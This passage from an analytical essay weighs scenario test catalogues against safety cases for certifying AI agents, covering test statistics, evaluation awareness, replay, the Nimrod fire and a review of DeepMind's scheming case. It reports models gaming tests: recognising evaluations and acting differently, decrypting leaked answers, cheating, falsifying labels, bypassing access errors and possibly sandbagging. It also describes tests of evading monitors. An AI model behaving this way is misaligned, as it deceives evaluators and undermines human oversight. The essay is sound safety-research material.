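Supporters can reply that a well-written rule would not let the safety case and the scenario tests substitute for each other. An agent that failed a required test could not be approved on the strength of its safety case, and a pass would not count as evidence about situations outside the catalogue. The reviewer would have to start with what the catalogue omits, so a safety case that merely repeated the scores would fail. This seems right about the formal rules, but they can't stop managers from caring more about the score that customers see. Publishing a short version of the safety case, with its main assumptions and open defeaters, would give customers something else to compare.

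The two parts can also improve each other if both are updated after incidents. After a leak like the one through the file converter, the regulator can add a test, and reviewers can ask every other company how it controls outgoing files. This requires somebody to read incident reports for that purpose. The EU code and SB 53 both require incident reports, but neither obliges the officials who receive them to turn them into new tests.

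## How much a finite set of tests shows about an open-ended agent

The catalogue-first position depends on test results holding in situations outside the catalogue, even if a regulator adds a test after every leak. Statistics gives an exact answer about whether they do for ideal tests, but for agents the answer also depends on how far the tests fall short of that ideal.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of its jobs, and testers give it a random sample of n jobs from the work it will do in real use. If the jobs are independent of one another, the chance that the agent completes all of them without a serious mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it does. By the usual convention, the testers can then rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is

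p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with certifying software that learned its task by reinforcement learning, uses the same formula with a 10% cut-off. About 45 clean runs are then enough to support a failure rate below 5%. For small p the formula simplifies, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that passes 600 scenarios without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. If it handles 10,000 invoices a month, that would be 50 bad jobs a month. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 jobs takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 50 cents a trial, that would cost $15,000, which many companies could afford.

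A good agent can fail such a test by bad luck. An agent that makes one serious mistake per 100,000 jobs is ten times better than the target, but it has a 26% chance of making at least one in 30,000 trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

### Running the same scenario again

Few catalogues contain 30,000 scenarios. A tester with 1,000 might run each one 30 times, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. The extra runs add some information, but they are not independent, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction once will probably obey it again.

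Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They divide the number of interviews by a "design effect", which for test runs is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.5 means that if one run fails, another run of that scenario fails about half the time. The design effect is then 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, and the 30,000 runs are worth only about 1,900 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.16%.

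Repeating each scenario more often would add little. Three runs of each are already worth 1,500 independent trials, and further runs could not raise that above 2,000. A tester who can pay for 30,000 runs should therefore use them on new scenarios. If no run fails, the correlation between runs of the same scenario is also a guess, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster.

A small change to a scenario can reveal failures that thousands of repeats of the original miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, includes an experiment by the outside evaluator Apollo Research in which the model could falsify data labels during a simulated research task. In one version, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The rule of three would put the failure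 rate below 0.015%. In the baseline version, the model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 11 times that bound, so the bound for one wording would have been misleading for the other.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

The rule of three treats all failures alike. Testers may also want to know how often the agent will meet a kind of situation that never came up in testing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the Good-Turing estimate of this frequency as the share of observations that are the only one of their kind in the sample. The method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

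Suppose the invoice agent does 1,000 trial jobs, and staff sort them into kinds. Most are ordinary invoices, duplicates, credit notes and so on, but 20 jobs are each the only example of their kind. The estimate is that 20/1,000, or 2%, of jobs soon after the trial will be of a kind it didn't include. This is because, if the 1,000 jobs were shuffled, the last one would differ in kind from all the other 999 only if it was one of those 20, and the chance of that is 2%.

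The estimate is most useful when nobody knows whether rare kinds of surprise form a heavy tail. In Koopman's example, a test fleet meets 1,000 surprises. Almost none would be the only one of its kind if there were 100 kinds, but about 990 would be if there were 100,000. In the second case, the estimate is that 99% of future surprises will be of a kind the fleet hasn't met. The makers can therefore use the number of one-offs to tell which case is theirs.

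*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random, as if testing an agent, and tracked the chance that the next session would contain a kind of failure they had not yet seen. That chance began at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it was under 10%, a much looser target than one in 10,000.

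This result depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the failures. They found 538 kinds among at most 1,033 failed sessions, so many kinds must have had only one or two examples. Broader categories would have made the unseen share smaller. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it.

The usual statistical bounds on the Good-Turing estimate assume that testers fix the sample size in advance. Developers commonly check the estimate after every batch instead and stop as soon as it looks good, so they stop too early more often than the stated 5% of the time. Li and colleagues' method lets them check as often as they like.

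Neither approach accounts for how much harm a failure does. The estimate counts each new kind of failure once, whether it is a misformatted date or the loss of a whole payment run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a failure too rare to sample could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm.

### How agents depart from the ideal

These calculations need trials that resemble real use. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found that an agent's conduct in one kind of office work did not predict its conduct in another. Some models never failed on patient records or refunds but often mishandled confidential fields and planted documents, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the reverse. An agent's clean record on refunds would therefore be poor evidence of how it would handle email from strangers.

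Long jobs are also harder to test. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's job can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each of 300 steps has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake, about 3% of jobs will contain one. Testers therefore have to count whole jobs as trials, and long jobs cost more to run. They can't test the steps separately to save money, because a spreadsheet misread at step 5 may do no damage until step 200.

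The agent's surroundings also change, so thirty thousand clean trials in March are weaker evidence by June if a supplier has redesigned its website in between. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the performance of an agent in commercial use changed at times when the company had recorded no new release. It also reports that a change in the mix of human graders had hidden a real improvement. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

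A model may also have seen the test material in training, or may find the answers while taking the test. Both are called contamination. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that answers had leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and software forums, where a model could find them during the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. If 600 published invoice scenarios leaked in the same way, a perfect score might show only that the model had seen those 600.

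The most basic problem is that attackers do not choose inputs at random. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in one of OpenAI's internal tests. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 330 attempts. In another test, which used 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%. An agent has no single failure rate for the rule of three to bound until someone specifies who is attacking, how often, and with what knowledge.

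### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters because every formula above bounds the failure rate under test conditions. If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will tighten that bound without making it a better guide to the failure rate in real use.

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness in three main ways, and the simplest is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest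 model scored highest. They report that the top score in an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work, which suggests that agent tests are especially easy to recognise.

Williams and colleagues found an even larger difference using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. But the model was asked directly, which is easier than noticing a test unprompted, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice by themselves.

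A second method is to read the model's written reasoning. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly because the testing period was short.

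Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own tests a year earlier. Willison (2025) quotes its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of a set of tests for blackmail and other extreme behaviour. The set consisted of many variants of three scenarios. The model had often written that they looked like tests, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised others without saying so. Because the variants were so similar, they added little independent evidence, and a model that recognised one as a test would probably recognise the others.

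The third method examines the model's internal activity, so it doesn't rely on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic went further and looked for cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, and criticises it for giving little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

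*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

A rough worst case shows how much this could weaken a certificate. Suppose an agent recognises 98.9% of its tests and is on its best behaviour whenever it does. Only about 330 of 30,000 clean trials would then show how it behaves in what it treats as real work. For those 330, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.9% on the failure rate, about 90 times the target. The clean score could not rule out such behaviour, although no study shows it in current agents.

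### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November experiment that found a much larger effect in a newer model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task.

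Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in tests and in similar situations in production. They looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models handled these situations well less often in the tests than in production.

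The models behaved worse in tests than at work, whereas most people fear that models behave well only while being tested. This seems to happen because models guess what a test measures and sometimes guess wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of the test's purpose. For example, a model that thinks it is taking a test of persistence might try to get around an access restriction that it would respect at work. In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that only telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

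The two findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment included the fact that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. If so, the OpenAI result is only partly reassuring. Tests that make an agent look worse than it is could lead a company to reject a good agent, but they are unlikely to let a dangerous one through. As models get better at guessing a test's purpose, agents could instead look safer in tests than they are in use.

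### Realistic environments, replay and hidden tests

Supporters of catalogues can reply that these are faults of particular tests, and that better tests, such as ones based on real work, can reduce them. *AlphaEval* (2026) contains 94 tasks built from the requirements of seven companies, including the ambiguous instructions and mixed file types that tidier benchmarks leave out. It measures whether agents do useful work, but safety testers could build scenarios in the same way. However, realistic tests take a lot of work to build, and the number of tests still matters. Even if an agent passed 94 independent tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.2%.

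Replaying old work can provide tests that are both realistic and numerous. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases, removed the last response from each and had a new model write another. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. The new model also classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

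Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the worst was 21 times too low. The prediction was that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, which engineers may be able to fix. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

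Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things. To avoid making real payments while testing an agent, for example, another language model has to simulate the payment system and other tools. In an experiment with coding tasks, the simulator had the original records, a copy of the code from the time, and examples of past tool responses, among other aids. A judge model shown a real and a simulated run picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

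OpenAI used this kind of replay before releasing GPT-6 Astra. In 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This category includes uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the monitor would probably have flagged an agent that sent a supplier's file to a public converter. It flagged neither model at the highest severity level. By the rule of three, that supports a rate of such actions below about one in 18,000, but only for that kind of task and only if the monitor misses nothing. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so replay reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

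Even a large replay will probably miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues and Li and colleagues both suggest improving the odds by deliberately choosing riskier cases and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose unreadable attachments make up one in 1,000 of the invoice agent's jobs. Testers could put them in half of the test jobs and count each resulting failure as 1/500 of a failure. A test of 1,000 jobs would then contain about 500 unreadable attachments instead of one. This method works well for hazards that somebody has already identified and whose frequency is known, but it can't reveal hazards nobody has thought of.

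Hidden tests mainly address contamination. OpenAI built some of its tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have learned them. In one of these tests, Astra tried to get around warnings and access errors in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes the broader measure of filtering descriptions of tests and monitoring out of the training data. This might make tests harder for models to recognise, though Cam acknowledges that the case for it rests largely on intuition so far.

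### The same tests inside a safety case

Putting test results into a safety case does not make them stronger evidence. Suppose the owner of the invoice agent claims that it obeys fewer than one planted instruction in 10,000, and cites 30,000 clean runs. A reviewer should ask how many different scenarios those runs covered, whether the model could recognise them as tests, and how closely they resembled the company's own mail. *EvalDetectBench* makes the similar point that a safety case relying on recognisable tests has to allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use.

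A safety case can, however, combine weaker claims that need fewer tests. Suppose the agent tries to pay an unapproved account in fewer than 1% of jobs, and the payment system lets through fewer than 1% of such attempts. If the two failures are independent, fewer than one job in 10,000 ends in a payment to an unapproved account. Supporting each claim with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean trials, while testing the combined rate directly would take about 30,000. The 600 trials give at least 90% confidence that both claims hold.

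The reduction in trials depends entirely on independence, as it did for the agent and its monitor. Testing independence directly would again take about 30,000 trials, so the evidence for it has to come from the system's design.

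## Whether safety arguments find faults or only persuade

If the evidence that two safeguards are independent has to come from a system's design, somebody has to judge that design. People judge arguments less carefully when they want the conclusion to be true. Critics of safety cases think this happens so often that a safety case mostly reassures the people who wrote it. Supporters think that writing the argument down lets other people find its faults.

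### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to produce such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among Leveson's objections.

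Suppose the owner of the invoice agent asks one team to show that the agent is safe and another to find a way for it to lose money. The first team will probably collect records of the agent's thousands of correct payments. The second has a reason to try the shell, so it is more likely to discover that the computer holds a password for the approved list, even if both teams are honest and equally skilled.

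Good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible".

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases had "much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. This claim is weaker, because Leveson gave no source for it and Peter Wilkinson writes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that published North Sea data do not support it. Wilkinson regulated the North Sea industry for ten years and helped set up safety-case regimes in Britain and Australia, so he has a stake in the answer. He largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias, and says it is why regulators in both countries challenge offshore safety cases so rigorously.

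It is also unclear whether safety cases cause more bias than other kinds of certification. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant reported seeing no systematic difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those in civil aviation. Some companies submit the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems.

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that there are few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from other changes made at the same time. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review dealt with perceived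 benefits, which people who have spent years on safety cases may overestimate. Wilkinson points out that prescriptive rules face the same problem, because they too depend on the claim that whoever follows them will be safe. A required test score for agents would likewise need evidence that it improves safety.

### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

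BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract from the review in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books).

Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod safety case "missed the key dangers", although BAE had listed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, as number H73. BAE had not assessed H73 properly and had left it "open" and "unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and did not tell its customer this at the handover meetings. The ministry's team then rated H73 as tolerable, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. BAE accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in its *Statement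 in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

The people involved identified the hazard, but nobody followed it up. Haddon-Cave put this down to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is confirmation bias, but it also treats a long run of passes as proof of safety, a mistake people can make just as easily with a scenario catalogue.

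Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally. The cases were too long, outside consultants wrote them, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be writing a safety case without talking to the clerks who handle its exceptions.

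Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He concluded that a competent safety case would have dealt with the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write shorter ones in-house and call them "risk cases", as a reminder that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The ministry later reviewed the idea and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues.

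### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers who have worked on safety cases for decades, have tried to build the search for faults into the method itself. They call the result Assurance 2.0. Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe and apply it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. For the invoice agent, it would work roughly like this:

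1. State the top claim precisely, including the system, the setting, the harm it rules out and how long the claim is meant to hold.
2. Break the claim into smaller ones and justify each step. If the smaller claims cover payments, emails and files, someone has to explain why nothing else the agent does could cause serious harm.
3. Weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
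4. Search for defeaters, and write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.
5. Answer each defeater, or record it as a remaining doubt, assess the risk and have someone accept it.
6. Only then judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

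The third step matters because a clean test result is much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe agent might recognise the tests. Suppose a safe agent has a 95% chance of a clean result on a set of tests and an unsafe agent has a 5% chance. A clean result is then 19 times as likely from a safe agent as from an unsafe one. If there is an even chance that an unsafe agent would recognise the tests and behave perfectly, its chance of a clean result rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%, and the ratio falls to about 1.8.

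But the even chance in that example is a guess, and so are most such figures in practice. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. Proponents usually support their methods with an example that gives a plausible answer, rather than with a controlled experiment. Barrett and colleagues left numbers out for similar reasons. They found that weighing the evidence made them think harder, but that the outputs were not directly useful.

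Barrett and colleagues also began by trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a technique they took from Leveson. Critics and supporters of safety cases want much the same thing here. A company can similarly require a written dissent, like the dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines for training runs. Writing a dissent about the Nimrod would have required someone to at least look at BAE's reports.

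### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, such a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how it is deployed, and the ability to use that knowledge.
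- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause this kind of harm, showing that it lacks either one is enough to rule the harm out. DeepMind used five tests of stealth. One required the model to spot a chance to undermine its task, act on it and remove the traces, and another required it to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Eleven further tests measured situational awareness. The model did badly enough on both sets for DeepMind to conclude that it was "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm.

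The six members of Barrett's team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Bloomfield was one of the authors, so this was not a neutral trial of Assurance 2.0. The paper lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. The table gives some examples, with an assessment of whether the test scores alone would have revealed them.

| Weakness | Who raised it | Would the scores have shown it? |
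|---|---|---|
| The model may have done badly on purpose | DeepMind | No, because a deliberate failure looks like any other |
| The human results used for comparison were few and noisy | DeepMind | Only if published with the number of people |
| A model may act too fast for human oversight | DeepMind | No |
| Nine of the 11 awareness tests depend on noticing that a configuration file needs changing | Reviewers | No, but reading the tests would |
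| The top claim covers all severe harm, while the argument covers only scheming | Reviewers | No |
| Instructions, memory and tools could supply awareness or stealth that the model lacks | Reviewers | Only if testers ran the whole system |
| People under ordinary oversight have caused severe harm | Reviewers | No |

The last weakness undermines the first part of the argument, in which DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need equal skill to do the same. DeepMind labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software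 error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the company lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe financial harm. They set that threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. CrowdStrike is still a good objection, although DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents and that its premise concerned deliberate sabotage. A model with the same access could make the same change on purpose and pass it off as a mistake, which wouldn't take exceptional stealth.

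The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model could not do these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. In one of the stealth tests, models had swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's argument. They note that for systems capable of severe harm, safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate that low by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

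DeepMind's own list of defeaters includes half of those in the review, which counts against the idea that authors only look for support. But DeepMind left these defeaters unresolved. It expected its conclusion to hold for the near future and did not estimate the remaining risk. BAE had similarly left hazard H73 open, but it kept quiet about its open hazards, while DeepMind published its doubts for anyone to use.

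The review can't show how well reviewers detect flaws in general, because nobody knew in advance how many flaws there were and no second team tried a different method. The team had already raised much of what the structured analysis later developed when they first read the paper, a week after studying the method, and members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. This suggests that much of what the team found came from their skill and their intent to find faults, and that Assurance 2.0 mainly helped them organise the work. The team also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or meant it as research.

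The cost is a problem for smaller companies. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks is 78 days, which would cost $93,600 at the $1,200 a day assumed earlier, compared with $12,000 for a ten-day review. An invoice agent with tight permissions needs much less scrutiny than a frontier model, but a company that pays for only ten days should probably spend them on a few experienced people told to find faults in the argument.

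### Finished systems

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, sort the objections to safety cases into fair and unfair ones. They accept the objection about confirmation bias as fair. They reject any criticism that assumes developers write safety cases only at the end of development, because developers don't do this in established practice.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues argue that most safety cases for frontier AI justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development. Tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits the engine, are one part of the argument for its safety.

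Writing the argument early means it can still change the system. Suppose the invoice agent's developers write down the claim "no supplier's bank details leave the company" before they build anything. They will soon ask why the agent needs open internet access, and may decide that it doesn't. If they write the same claim a week before launch, removing the access could break half of the agent's functions, and they will be tempted to keep it and cite some tests that found no leaks. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the argument for a frontier model could influence how developers train the model to limit its knowledge of weapons, or whether they adopt a design that makes its reasoning harder to read.

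They also argue that AI developers can't rely on the record of safety cases in other safety-critical industries if the developers take the name and the diagrams but leave out the work those industries do during design. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues, who brought safety cases to frontier AI, justified them partly by their use in those industries.

Developers often find out what a language model can do only after training it, so some testing of the finished model is unavoidable. The criticism applies more fully to agents, because their developers choose the tools, permissions and monitoring and can change them all before anyone uses the agent.

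Feakins and colleagues also answer the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that safety cases harm people's reasoning and thinks developers should focus on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

### Language models as writers and reviewers

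Large safety cases are hard for people to read. One for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with that much material may check the presentation and neglect the argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) therefore asked four language models to act as reviewers. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, based the models' instructions on those rules, and gave the models safety arguments and similar cases from healthcare, cars and computing.

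Most of the models wrote fairly good reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1. But they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Much newer models have since replaced all four and would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can score well on all three while missing the most important flaw.

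In the past, a good safety case was a sign that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that this no longer holds, since a language model can produce a coherent argument that nobody at the company understands. The Nimrod safety case shows that people could already produce paperwork without understanding, but it took years and was visibly full of gaps, with 40% of its hazards marked open. A language model could fill all of those gaps with plausible text in minutes, and an assessor would lose the most obvious warning sign.

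As a remedy, the paper proposes that whoever approves a system write a short statement of what they do and don't understand, and be tested on whether they can explain the argument, predict what the system will do, and challenge and revise the case. For the invoice agent, an assessor could ask the finance director what would happen if the payment system failed halfway through a batch. The researchers have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

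A company can also measure how well its reviewers, human or not, find flaws. It could plant 20 known flaws in a copy of the safety case and count how many they catch. Or it could compare two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so it is reasonable to guess that the second reviewer's ten flaws are also half of the total, which would be 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about four would remain.

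That estimate depends on the reviewers having different blind spots. Suppose there are again 20 flaws, but both reviewers are copies of the same language model and nine of their findings overlap. Together they have found 13 flaws, and the same calculation gives a total of about 13, so the review looks complete even though it missed seven. DeepMind's ten defeaters and the reviewers' 20 can't be compared in this way, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before they finished their own.

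## Whether field feedback catches unknown hazards in time

Reviewers will miss some flaws in a safety case, however carefully they read it. UL 4600 relies on field experience to expose these flaws, mainly through safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is probably false. Scenario catalogues also depend on field experience, because many of their new scenarios come from incidents. Supporters of safety arguments expect this feedback to arrive soon enough to prevent serious harm, but sceptics doubt that it will for agents, which can do a lot of damage before anyone reads a log.

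Feedback prevents serious harm only under four conditions:

- The hazard produces early signs that somebody can observe.
- Whoever observes them tells people who have the power to act.
- Those people act before the serious harm happens.
- The system stays the same for long enough that data about its past behaviour still apply.

The cost of a delay is easy to estimate:

expected serious harms before the fix = near misses per month × months until the fix ÷ near misses per serious harm

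In the earlier taxi example, the fleet had 24 close passes a month and one collision for every 500 close passes. If the company takes two months to fix the problem, it should expect about 0.1 collisions in that time, and if it takes a year, about 0.6. When the invoice agent uploads a supplier's file to a public server, there are no near misses beforehand, because every upload is a leak. The expected number of leaks is therefore the monthly rate of uploads multiplied by the number of months the fix takes.

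### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which could not avoid hitting her too. Cruise later explained that the taxi's software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet (six metres), dragging her.

The exact sequence was unusual, and a catalogue built from ordinary traffic would probably have missed it. But even without foreseeing the other driver, a reviewer could have asked what the car should do after it hits somebody. That question belongs on any reasonable list, and the safe answer is to stay still until someone knows where the person is.

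Field feedback had little chance of preventing the injury. It could have helped only if Cruise's software had also misclassified earlier, harmless collisions and somebody had studied them. Such collisions are probably too rare for a small fleet to learn much from.

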